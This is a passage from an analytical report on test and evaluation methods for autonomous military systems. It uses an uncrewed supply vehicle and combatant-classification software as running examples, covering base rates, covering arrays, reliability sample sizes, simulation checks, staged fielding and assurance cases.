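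Five runs are too few to prove that the clothing caused the Accord's failures. If clothing made no difference, there would still be about a 22% chance that both successes came when the dummy wore ordinary clothing. But the CR-V, from the same manufacturer, had failed in a similar way. In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy in every run, whatever the dummy wore, so a daytime trial would not have revealed these failures.

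The supply vehicle is slower than these cars, and its lidar provides its own light. But strong reflections can distort a lidar scan, so the team should still test the vehicle at night with people dressed as medics, rescue workers and road crews, who are among those most likely to be standing in a damaged street.

### The crash in Tempe

In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the sensors detected Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's design had not considered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

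Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she was going. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. A feature meant to prevent needless braking then delayed the response by a second. The car had first detected Herzberg more than 100 m away, and at its speed of about 19 m/s, hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 m.

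The car would have passed a test that put dummies only on crosswalks, because the test would have been based on the same assumption the designers made. Testers should therefore place people where the map and the traffic rules suggest there should be none. In the supply vehicle's town, rubble may block the pavements and force people to walk in the road, and families may shelter in a building that the map marks as derelict.

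The vehicle also shouldn't need to recognise a person before it brakes. A good trial would block its path with a person-sized object that the software cannot classify, and the vehicle would pass only if it stopped. The trial would also measure any programmed delay before braking.

For a weapon, the equivalent of braking is holding fire. Designers would repeat Uber's mistake if they assumed that all civilians had left an area and let the software treat everyone still there as a combatant. Some people always stay behind because they are old, ill or caring for someone who is.

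### When few people are combatants

Suppose a weapon's software classifies each person it detects as a combatant or a civilian, and is right 95% of the time about each group. It examines 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are combatants. It correctly flags 19 of the 20 as combatants, but it also flags 49 of the 980 civilians (5%). Of the 68 people it flags, 72% are civilians.

In general, if *p* is the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants that the software flags and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags, then

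share of flagged people who are civilians = (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*)

The same software gives very different results in different places:

| Combatants per 1,000 people | People flagged | Civilians among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 200 | 230 | 40 | 17% |
| 20 | 68 | 49 | 72% |
| 2 | 52 | 50 | 96% |

A trial with equal numbers of actors in each role corresponds to the first row. Such a trial would make the software seem acceptable to some buyers, although most of the people it flagged in the town would be civilians.

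Overall accuracy is therefore a bad pass mark, because a program that flags nobody correctly classifies 98% of the people in the town. A better pass mark limits the share of flagged people who are civilians, for a stated population. To keep that share to 1% in this town while finding 19 of the 20 combatants, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 5,100, about 1/255 of its current rate.

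A second classifier would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If the system then treated people as combatants only when both classifiers flagged them, it would misidentify only two or three of the 980 civilians and still find 18 combatants. But both classifiers may mistake a man carrying a length of pipe on his shoulder for a combatant, especially if they were trained on the same pictures. Testers should include such lookalikes and report how often the classifiers make the same mistake.

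An operator who reviews all 68 people could also screen out many of the civilians, but only with enough time and more information than the picture that misled the software.

The results can go out of date when the population changes. If families return after a ceasefire, the share of combatants falls, and the team can recalculate the result without a new trial. If the civilians' behaviour or clothing changes, the error rate itself may change. For example, more people carry long tools at harvest time, and some may wear old army coats in winter. If these changes raised the error rate for civilians from 5% to 10%, the software would flag 98 of them instead of 49. The approval should therefore state which population the testers assumed and require a new test if that population changes greatly.

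### How to test for doubt

To score a classifier, testers need to know the right answers. In an exercise they do, because they have scripted one role-player as a shepherd and another as a scout pretending to be one. But role-players reveal their intentions in ways that the exercise's director has thought of, whereas real scouts try to hide theirs.

The team could ask several officers and military lawyers to judge each recorded scene independently. The scenes they agree on can become ordinary test items. The rest can test the rule on doubt, and the weapon passes those only if it holds fire or asks an operator. A classifier that must always choose between "combatant" and "civilian" would fail many of them because it has no output for uncertain cases.

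*Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) describes a collection of scenarios from the United Nations' disarmament research institute for examining how such weapons could comply with the law in realistic operations. The collection is meant to inform governments, but test teams could turn the scenarios into scenes and have a panel judge them.

This method covers only the doubts that panel members have. A weapon may produce a wrong result with high confidence in a scene that nobody thought to include, much as the Accord drove straight at a dummy in bright clothing.

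### The case that tests cannot validate these judgements

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In a March position paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance exactly whom or what it will strike, when or where, because the weapon responds to its surroundings using a generalised description of a target.

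This argument is right about a real limit of testing, because a trial produces error rates but the law applies to each attack. A commander who knows that 1% of flagged people are civilians still doesn't know whether the next person flagged is a civilian. Artillery crews also accept some uncertainty about what a shell will hit, but they choose the place and time and can find out who is there. The argument is therefore strongest against a weapon that searches a district for hours, and much weaker against one that attacks vehicles on an empty stretch of road for five minutes.

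An ICRC advocacy paper from August adds that AI "exponentially increases unpredictability", especially if it can respond differently to the same input (ICRC, 2026). "Exponentially" overstates the evidence. Testers can measure how much responses to the same input vary by repeating a run. New surroundings are a harder problem, because software that always gives the same output for the same input may still fail when someone wears an unfamiliar coat.

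Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for complying with the law. In 2012, it gave the example of a mother running towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a person would understand her fear, while a machine might detect only armed figures and someone charging. That prediction is weaker now, because a test set could include toy guns and a modern system might well pass. The stronger argument is that no test set can include every such scene, and people disagree about the right answer to many of them.

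Human Rights Watch also criticises how the Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an unintended engagement. The 2012 version covered force that resulted in damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to attack, while the 2023 version covers force used "against" them. Human Rights Watch reads the new definition as excluding cases where a weapon hits the intended tank but also kills a family beside it. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Testers can avoid the problem by recording every civilian within the area of effect, whether or not the weapon was aimed at them.

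The ICRC's proposed rules would remove the need to test much of what testers cannot measure. They would prohibit weapons triggered by the presence of a person and limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). This would exclude a house that an army uses as a headquarters, because it becomes a target only through its use. A tank has a recognisable shape, so testers can measure how often a weapon mistakes a tractor or a bus for one. They would still need to test what the weapon does when civilians are close by or the tank's crew is climbing out to surrender.

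The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a ban on weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The words "in practice" matter to a test team because a weapon designed to attack vehicles might also attack a motorcyclist, and only a trial would show it.

### The case that tested systems can reduce harm

In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US government argued that autonomy could protect civilians. It said munitions could destroy or disable themselves after missing a target, software could help commanders find out where civilians are, and more accurate weapons could do less damage around a target. Machines could also reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot can take more risks to identify a target because it doesn't have to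 protect its own life.

Parts of this case are easy to test. A team can fire 1,000 munitions and count how many fail to disable themselves, a test that doesn't depend on recognising civilians. Comparing the system with soldiers is also fair in principle, since frightened and exhausted soldiers kill civilians by mistake. To make the comparison, the team could show soldiers and the system the same scenes under the same time pressure and count how many civilians each would have attacked.

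However, an average improvement may not help the people at greatest risk. Research cited by Kidd and Spivey found that automatic braking reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but had no benefit on unlit roads at night, where pedestrians are most likely to die. A weapon could likewise make fewer mistakes than soldiers on an open plain but more in a crowded market. Greater accuracy also does not protect people in a building that an outdated record still lists as a military base.

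Testing can support a narrow claim, such as that a weapon mistook fewer than one bus in 10,000 for an armoured vehicle under stated conditions. It cannot establish that every attack by that weapon will be lawful, because someone who knows the circumstances of the particular day and place has to judge whether the attack is proportionate and whether there is doubt that the target is military. This is a good reason to keep autonomous weapons away from decisions about individual people, but it does not justify skipping the measurements that are possible.

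Governments have not settled the dispute. A five-day UN conference in Geneva ended on 20 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Edwards reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules. For now, national test requirements are one of the main safeguards.

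### The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff

Under a 2022 plan, the Pentagon hired people with the knowledge to help design these tests, but most of their jobs no longer exist. Their work was to study where civilians live and what they depend on, question assumptions before strikes, and learn from past harm.

*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica article published by Defense One, reports that the total number of civilian-protection staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the rest of the military, went from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East,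 kept one person from a team that Defense One puts at 16 people and The Intercept at ten.

Central Command had warned Hegseth that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification", the error that classifier tests are meant to measure. In May, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by its deadline. It also found that the department might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, disagreed that the department needed a new plan to comply.

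Colby had nevertheless proposed in April to restore the programme with 70 full-time staff. Senior commanders supported the plan, but it was still a proposal in August. In September, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the effort, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

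It is unclear whether any of the remaining staff help test autonomous systems. The Inspector General mostly describes work on planning, targeting, training and exercises. The closest link to testing is an update to the military's system-safety standard, which the Inspector General counts as progress under the plan. In June, Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for autonomous weapons, had anyone dedicated to reducing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. Two dozen people could not attend every trial, but they could help choose the population figures, write scripts for role-players and judge ambiguous scenes.

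The Center of Excellence has also developed an AI assistant that analyses information about civilians in an area. It reportedly cut assessment time by 97% in an army exercise, but that figure measures only speed. Testers could measure accuracy by running the assistant on a district that the team has already surveyed on foot and counting the clinics, shelters and schools it misses.

Losing records may damage testing more than losing staff. The Pentagon stopped work on a database of civilian harm in 2025. In May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran, and that there was no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Days later, he testified that staff had checked the reports over a weekend and matched only the Minab school to an American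 strike, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*. Without reliable records of whom its weapons harm, the Pentagon cannot tell whether a system that did well in trials also does well in war, and it has little evidence for its argument that tested systems spare civilians.

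## Which combinations should be run, and how many runs are enough?

In war, inaccurate targeting, failed radios and civilian presence often occur together. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The aircraft's crew and other people made every decision, so autonomy did not cause the strike, but U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) traces how several degraded conditions combined.

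The gunship took off 69 minutes early to support special forces in the city, without the information a crew normally gets. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reports that the gunship's satellite radio then failed, so the crew could not receive the list of protected sites in flight either. After someone fired a missile at the aircraft, it moved several miles away from the city centre, and its sensors located targets less precisely from that distance. The ground force sent the coordinates of a Taliban-held compound, but the crew's system placed them in an open field. The crew then found a large compound about 300 m away, which was the hospital. The ground force could not see this compound but confirmed it as the target.

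The crew fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes. The investigation counted 30 deaths, while MSF's *Kunduz* (2016) gives 42, including 14 MSF staff. MSF had sent the hospital's position to several American commands. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the military's no-strike list had the correct location, but the crew could not readily access the list. The investigation found that the ground force's orders broke the rules for using force, so working equipment might not have prevented the strike.

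Shortly before the attack, the aircraft moved back over the city and its sensors became more accurate. A crew member re-entered the coordinates and found a second compound, which was the real target. A vague description over the radio then led the crew back to the hospital. A sensor test at that moment would have given a good result, because the remaining error was in what the crew believed. Testers of autonomous systems therefore need some runs in which an input fails and then recovers. For the supply vehicle, they could jam satellite navigation until the software places the vehicle on the wrong street, then restore the signal and check whether the software corrects the error.

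### Ten conditions at three levels

A test team might describe the supply vehicle's trip with ten conditions, each at three levels:

| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | True signal | Jammed | False signal |
| Radio link | Good | Intermittent | Lost |
| Camera | Clean | Muddy | No picture |
| Lidar | Normal | Distances 0.5 m too long | Off |
| Map | Correct | Missing a wall | Shifted by 2 m |
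| Walls along the street | Intact | Damaged | Flattened |
| Road surface | Smooth | Cobbles | Mud |
| Light | Overcast day | Low sun | Night |
| People nearby | None | One | Crowd |
| Load | Empty | Half | Full |

Ten conditions with three settings each can be combined in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. At a little over 13 minutes per trip, one vehicle would need 547 days of continuous driving to try each combination once. An eleventh condition with three settings would triple that time.

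### Covering arrays

A covering array is a much shorter list of runs that still includes every combination of any two conditions, or of any three or more if the team chooses. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, gives an array that covers every pair of settings for four conditions in nine runs instead of 81. For four of the supply vehicle's conditions, it looks like this:

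| Run | Satellite navigation | Radio link | Camera | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Good | Clean | None |
| 2 | Jammed | Intermittent | Muddy | None |
| 3 | False | Lost | No picture | None |
| 4 | True | Intermittent | No picture | One |
| 5 | Jammed | Lost | Clean | One |
| 6 | False | Good | Muddy | One |
| 7 | True | Lost | Muddy | Crowd |
| 8 | Jammed | Good | No picture | Crowd |
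| 9 | False | Intermittent | Clean | Crowd |

Run 5 combines jamming with a lost radio link, run 7 combines a lost link with a crowd, and run 8 combines jamming with a crowd. No run includes all three, although that combination is the closest to what happened in Kunduz. A team that wants to test it must add it by hand or use an array that covers three-way combinations.

Mathematicians have published the sizes of the smallest arrays they know. For ten conditions at three levels, Colbourn and colleagues (2010) list these:

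| Conditions combined | Combinations to cover | Runs in the smallest known array | Driving time for one vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 405 | 14 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 3,240 | 45 | 10 hours |
| 4 | 17,010 | 159 | 35 hours |
| 5 | 61,236 | 483 | 4.5 days |
| 6 | 153,090 | 1,449 | 13 days |

So few runs are enough because each run covers many combinations. A single run with ten conditions contains 45 pairs and 120 triples. Smaller arrays may exist, since Colbourn and colleagues ruled out only those with fewer than 13 runs for pairs and 39 for triples. The standard online tables of array sizes closed in 2025, but Grömping points to archived copies, and free software can generate the arrays.

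The guarantee depends on how the team divides the conditions, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for software that answers questions about pictures. Suppose the team replaces the camera row with two rows, one for the kind of fault and one for its severity. An array for pairs will still include both heavy mud and mud with a crowd, but it may leave out heavy mud with a crowd, because that is now a combination of three conditions.

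A run can also fail to test some of its conditions. If the vehicle won't set off without a camera picture, runs 3, 4 and 8 don't test how it responds to jamming or people. The team should introduce the fault halfway along the route and replace any run that ends before its other conditions have had an effect. It should also remove impossible pairs of conditions, while making sure the useful combinations from the same run are still tested.

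Arrays normally ignore the order in which conditions occur. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) show that three kinds of image distortion at six levels each, including none, give 216 combinations, but 916 if the order of the distortions matters. Nobody could test every order for ten conditions, so the team has to choose a few sequences from its hazard analysis, such as jamming before and after the vehicle enters a street without walls.

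### How many conditions usually interact

Small arrays are worth using only if most failures need just a few conditions to coincide. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two factors caused most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that no failure needed more than six factors, across thousands of failure reports.

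Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo state in *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing* that testing every combination of *n* conditions is effectively as good as testing everything, if no fault needs more than *n* conditions and each condition has a small number of separate values. Mud on a lens doesn't meet the second requirement, because the area covered varies continuously. A vehicle that copes with a quarter of the lens covered and with half may still fail at 40%, where the software still relies on an image that it should ignore. The boundary searches described earlier are better at finding that kind of failure.

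Results from ordinary software also may not hold for neural networks. Arif and colleagues tested image and language classifiers with one or two distortions at a time, then trained a second model to predict the results with three or four. The second model's overall error was under 7%, which suggests that tests with few distortions can predict much of what happens with more. But the overall error can be low even if the model misses one disastrous combination, and the study tested classifiers alone, not complete systems with brakes and operators.

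Their method includes a check for interaction. If the supply vehicle completes 90% of runs with a muddy camera and 80% in low sun, it should complete about 72% with both if the two problems act independently. A result of 40% would mean that they make each other worse, and the team should then test the pair in combination with other conditions. The statistical approximation behind this check requires at least 24 runs if the predicted success rate is 72%, but almost 900 if it is 99%, so for a reliable vehicle the check is practical mainly in simulation.

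At Kunduz, at least six circumstances contributed: the early launch, the failed radio, the move away from the city, the misleading coordinates, a similar building nearby and a ground force that could not see it. Nobody can say how many were necessary. Several involved people and procedures, which the software studies did not aim to count. A sensible plan for the supply vehicle is to use the 1,449-run array in simulation and the 45-run array on a closed range, then add the combinations that rank highest for harm.

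### The number of failure-free runs

A single run of each combination can reveal a fault that always occurs, but it will usually miss a fault that occurs one time in ten. The team has to repeat runs to find out how reliable the vehicle is.

Let *R* be the vehicle's reliability, the probability that it completes a run without failure. If runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *Rⁿ*. The team wants a test that an unreliable vehicle would probably fail. For a confidence level *C*, it therefore chooses *n* so that a vehicle at the minimum acceptable reliability would pass with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*:

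*Rⁿ* = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

rounded up to a whole run. At 95% confidence, the supply vehicle would need:

| Reliability to show | Runs without a failure | Driving time for one vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 6 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 66 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 28 days |

Each extra nine of required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of test runs needed by about ten. Even 99.9% may be too low, because a force that runs 1,000 supply trips a day would still have one failure a day on average. Sparrow and colleagues note that the military accepts some explosive systems only if the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million. To show one in a million by driving, the supply vehicle would need about three million runs without a failure, or 76 years on the road. Programmes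 have to support figures like that with analysis as well as tests.

Good vehicles will also often fail this test. A vehicle that is 95% reliable, well above a 90% requirement, has only a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure. A team can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but it then needs 46 runs to support the same claim. It cannot switch to the longer test after seeing a failure in run 20. When no failures are allowed, people are also tempted to declare a bad run invalid because of a loose cable or a badly placed dummy. The team should write down what makes a run invalid before testing starts, and report every run it discards.

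The formula relies on four assumptions:

- **The runs are independent.** One result must not make the next more likely to be the same.
- **The runs represent real use.** Twenty-nine clean trips on dry roads say little about trips in mud.
- **The vehicle stays the same.** A software change may start the count again.
- **The team notices every failure.** A silent failure counts even if it harms nobody.

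The second assumption is the weakest for military systems. Sparrow and colleagues argue that statistical sampling will not work for complex autonomous systems, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise, even without an enemy. An enemy will also create the situations that the system handles worst. If only three of the 29 clean runs included jamming, those three are enough to establish only 37% reliability under jamming at the same confidence.

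This objection rules out a single reliability figure for "use in war", but not separate figures for specific conditions. A team can require 299 clean runs under jamming on cobbles, and another 299 with people stepping into the road. A covering array cannot supply either figure by itself, because its runs give rare and common conditions equal weight.

### When identical copies fail together

In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) quotes a retired general who said the aircraft lost navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications. The software apparently could not handle the change of date, but all six aircraft got home safely.

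A single fault caused all six aircraft to fail. Testing more aircraft on one side of the line would not have found it, and adding identical supply vehicles to a test run has the same limitation. Suppose ten identical vehicles drive together on 30 outings and complete all 300 trips. If they share software, a map and the weather, and would all succeed or fail together, the team has only 30 independent results. Those support a claim of about 90% reliability, rather than the 99% that 300 independent results would support.

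Shared faults also change what a commander should expect. Suppose each of 100 vehicles has a 1% chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, an average of one vehicle fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below one in a million. If all the failures come from a shared trigger that occurs on one day in 100, the average is the same, but all 100 vehicles fail on the same day. A three-day trial has a 97% chance of missing that trigger, however many vehicles take part.

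To find faults that all the vehicles share, a team should vary whatever the vehicles have in common. It can set the clock to the end of a month or a leap day, change the map supplier's file, restart every vehicle at once and drive on many days. The test report should give the number of trips and how many days, places and software versions they covered.

### What simulation adds

If the supply vehicle's software could run at ten times normal speed on each of 100 computers, simulating all 59,049 combinations would take about 13 hours. Repeating each combination 299 times, with small changes in timing and in how people move, would take more than five months. Covering arrays are useful in a simulator too, because running fewer combinations leaves time to repeat each one.

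Simulation can also show how a whole fleet behaves. The Department of Defense recommends live, virtual and constructive testing, which combines real equipment, people operating simulated equipment, and fully simulated forces. A team with one real supply vehicle could test it alongside 99 simulated copies and jam them all. If every vehicle then calls the same operator for help, the team will see the requests queue up, which would not happen in a trial with one vehicle.

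But 2,995 clean runs in a simulator demonstrate 99.9% reliability only under the simulated conditions. If the simulated jammer is too weak, more runs will not correct the result. To check the simulator, the team should use it to predict the results of the range runs and record the predictions before those runs take place. It should then compare measurements as well as passes and failures. For example, the simulated and real vehicles might both stop in time on cobbles, while the position error grows by 2 cm per second in the simulator and 6 cm per second on the range. The simulator then underestimates position error on cobbles, so its result for a longer street cannot be trusted.

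The check must include runs in which the simulator predicts the vehicle will fail. Otherwise, the live and simulated results may match only because every run was easy. If 45 live runs were a random sample of the 59,049 simulated ones and all 45 matched, the formula for failure-free runs would show, at 95% confidence, only that the simulator was right in at least about 93.5% of runs, so as many as 3,800 of its results could still be wrong. The team should use further live runs to test the combinations where a wrong result would do most harm.

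The match also holds only for the conditions the team compared. If a model predicts braking well on dry cobbles, that is no reason to trust it on ice. Some of Apollo's simulated failures did not reappear on a real car, which is another reason to judge a simulator separately for each condition.

### When an update makes old results void

A software update breaks the assumption that the vehicle stays the same. How much evidence is lost depends on what the changed part can affect:

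| Change | Results that usually remain valid | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New layout of the operator's screen | Driving tests, if the screen's code cannot affect driving | Tests with operators |
| New threshold for emergency braking | Detection range and antenna tests | Stopping tests and false alarms |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Brake and antenna measurements | The covering array and all failure-free runs that depend on detection |
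| New satellite receiver | Tests that never used position | Jamming, spoofing and recovery |
| New enemy jammer, with no change to the vehicle | Tests without jamming | Jamming tests, including those with other faults |

Retraining deserves the most caution because it can change the detector's response to almost any picture. Adding photographs of people in ponchos may help the software detect them but make it worse at detecting wheelchairs. If the team had 200 clean runs before retraining and gets 99 afterwards, only the 99 count for the new version, and they are too few to claim 99% reliability.

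The second column of the table depends on good separation between programs. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which means keeping critical software apart from the rest. Without it, a new screen layout could use too much memory and delay the brakes, so the driving tests would need repeating too.

Frequent software updates limit how much reliability a team can demonstrate. If the software changes weekly, one vehicle driving without a break can complete about 756 trips on each version, enough to show 99.6% reliability. More vehicles would help only if they provided independent results. A faster first check is to run the old and new versions through the same simulated cases and examine every case where they behave differently. This finds many unintended changes within hours, but it misses any fault that both versions share.

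Updating half the fleet first also limits the damage from a new shared fault, because the other half can keep delivering supplies if the new version fails. But if the old version has a dangerous flaw, it may be better to stop the vehicles still running it until they are updated.

### The case for fielding early

*Testing and Evaluation of Military Systems in a High Stakes Environment* (Moyer, 2010), an undergraduate thesis at MIT, describes constant pressure to get equipment to troops quickly. The pressure is reasonable, because soldiers have to drive the supply trucks while an uncrewed vehicle is in trials.

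The best argument for learning in use comes from Ukraine, where ground robots already carry supplies at the front and drone makers can test and revise their products against real jamming. The companies in the Alaska trial had four days against old equipment. No test range offers as much exposure to a real enemy as the war does, and a vehicle's protection can become outdated during a long trial.

The United States also wants to speed the adoption of autonomous systems and robots across its armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for this purpose on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not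 testing.

Wood also argues that if every reported failure brings calls to cancel a programme, developers will hide failures, and hidden faults will reach the field. This is a persuasive argument for tolerating failures in trials, where engineers can study them and nobody has to depend on the machine. It gives much less support to discovering the same faults on a public street.

Moyer also describes how cutting tests can waste time. The US Army planned too little testing for an anti-aircraft gun called DIVAD, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985 amid criticism from the press and Congress. The M-1 tank also faced criticism, but it had extensive test results and was not cancelled. Moyer acknowledges that the two programmes differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

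### People who did not accept the risk

A soldier who sends out an unreliable supply vehicle knows something about the danger and may gain from taking the risk, but a resident of the town may know nothing about the vehicle and gain nothing from it. At Kunduz, MSF's staff could not protect their patients even though they had told the military where they were.

The choice can look different when deaths among both soldiers and residents are counted. Suppose soldiers drive the supply route 100 times a day, and one trip in 2,000 kills the driver. If the army waits 28 days to complete 2,995 test runs, one or two soldiers would die in that time. Suppose the army instead fields the vehicle after 299 clean runs, and it kills a resident on one trip in 1,000, a rate that 299 clean runs cannot rule out. The vehicle would then kill about three residents in the same 28 days.

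With other figures, early fielding would save lives overall. That total matters, but it should not settle the question by itself, because the army would be moving danger from its own soldiers to people who had no say. Learning about failures after fielding also works badly when they are rare and severe. An army may need a thousand trips to discover a fault that kills on one trip in a thousand, and the fault will probably have killed someone by then.

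### When a staged release meets both demands

A staged release starts with few vehicles in a restricted setting and widens as evidence arrives. For the supply vehicle, it might have three stages:

| Stage | Setting | Evidence needed to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five vehicles on a military road that residents cannot enter | Covering arrays in simulation and on the range |
| 2 | The town at 1.5 m/s, with a soldier who walks alongside and can cut the power | 299 clean trips in stage 1, plus range tests with dummies |
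| 3 | The town at 5 m/s without an escort | 299 clean trips in stage 2, plus 2,995 clean simulated runs with people, from a model that matches the range tests |

The first stage gets supplies moving and exposes the vehicle to real jamming. Those 299 trips can count as evidence of how reliable its navigation and radio link are, but not of how well it detects people or how it behaves around residents. In the second stage, a vehicle that takes one second to respond and brakes at 2 m/s² stops within about 2 m. The team should record a failure every time the escort has to cut the power. The escort takes on a risk that the vehicle was supposed to remove, but only for a limited number of trips and with some knowledge of the danger.

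The restrictions must still work when the vehicle fails. A software boundary that depends on satellite navigation will not keep a jammed vehicle on the military road, but a concrete barrier will. For the same reason, the escort's switch needs a cable or a separate mechanical control. Commanders also need the power to return every vehicle to an earlier stage, and a rule requiring them to do so after a serious or unexplained failure.

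This approach satisfies both sides when the early setting is useful to the army and keeps uninvolved people out of danger. A weapon that intercepts drones over open water could meet both conditions if ships and aircraft stay clear. A weapon meant to search a crowded district for fighters could not, because even one would put residents at risk on its first mission. Using fewer weapons would limit the scale of a failure, but it would not make the first trial any fairer to those residents.

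## What must a developer or agency be able to explain?

Someone has to approve the supply vehicle before it moves from a military road into the town, and a record of 299 trips without a failure may not be enough to decide on. The approver can ask the developer to report its tests, to justify treating them as a guide to real use, or to explain why the vehicle behaves as it does. Each request is harder to meet than the one before.

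| Demand | Question about the supply vehicle | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | What did the team test, and what happened? | The FAA's drone criteria; the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 |
| Justify | Why do runs on a closed range represent this town? | UL 4600 (an American standard for autonomous products), the British defence standard 00-56 and the United Nations driving regulation; Manual 5000.101 in part |
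| Explain | Why did the vehicle brake for one person and drive on towards another? | The Red Cross, for the effects of weapons; Manual 5000.101 in part |

A developer that honestly reports 299 runs on dry asphalt has met the reporting requirement, but it has given no reason to expect the same result on cobbles. A developer might also explain perfectly why its braking rule should work after testing it only twice.

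### Data cards, model cards and the operator's predictions

The Department of Defense manual requires each programme's test strategy to include data cards and model cards. A data card records where the data came from, how people collected and labelled them, and which choices affected the model. A model card records the model's purpose, its performance under different conditions, and its limits. The cards for the supply vehicle's pedestrian detector might show that nine-tenths of the training pictures came from three towns in summer, and that the detector misses 30% of people lying down. The approver would know that there is almost no evidence about winter, but would still have to decide whether the vehicle may drive in snow.

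One clause of the manual comes closer to requiring a justification, because it requires test organisations to define the full range of conditions in which the system will operate, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for how it performs across that range. The manual doesn't specify how detailed the rationale must be, so a single page might be enough.

The manual also lists interpretability, or how well people can interpret a model's decisions, among the qualities that inform the evaluation, but it sets no minimum. It requires an assessment of how well users can predict the system, which is easier to test. The team could pause an exercise at random moments, ask the operator what the vehicle will do in the next ten seconds, and then resume. An operator might be right nine times out of ten in normal driving but only four times out of ten after the satellite signal disappears, when the vehicle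 is most likely to need help. The report should give the two scores separately.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which a top claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest claims rest on concrete evidence.

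A claim has to be specific enough for a result to contradict it. "The vehicle is safe" is too vague, but a test could disprove "the vehicle stops within 1 m of its planned path". The evidence may come from tests, simulations, mathematical proofs or design documents. The argument is the reason that evidence supports the claim, and it's easy to leave out because the connection seems obvious to whoever ran the test. Assumptions are things the case relies on without showing they are true, such as that mechanics maintain the brakes.

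The last part is a list of what the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing calls "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For each one, the developer writes an answer or admits that it has none yet.

Many developers draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where a box labelled "jamming tests" looks the same whether the team did three runs or 300. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the diagrams can help people notice missing evidence but give little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

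### A case for stopping when satellite navigation is lost

Suppose the developer's top claim is that in at least 99% of cases where the supply vehicle loses satellite navigation in the approved town, it stops within 1 m of its planned path without hitting anyone or blocking an important entrance.

The hardest situation is a street without walls for the lidar to match, where the vehicle has only dead reckoning. Its software assumes that the sideways error grows by 6 cm per second, the rate on cobbles, and starts braking when the computed error reaches 0.75 m. With invented test results, the case could look like this:

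| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
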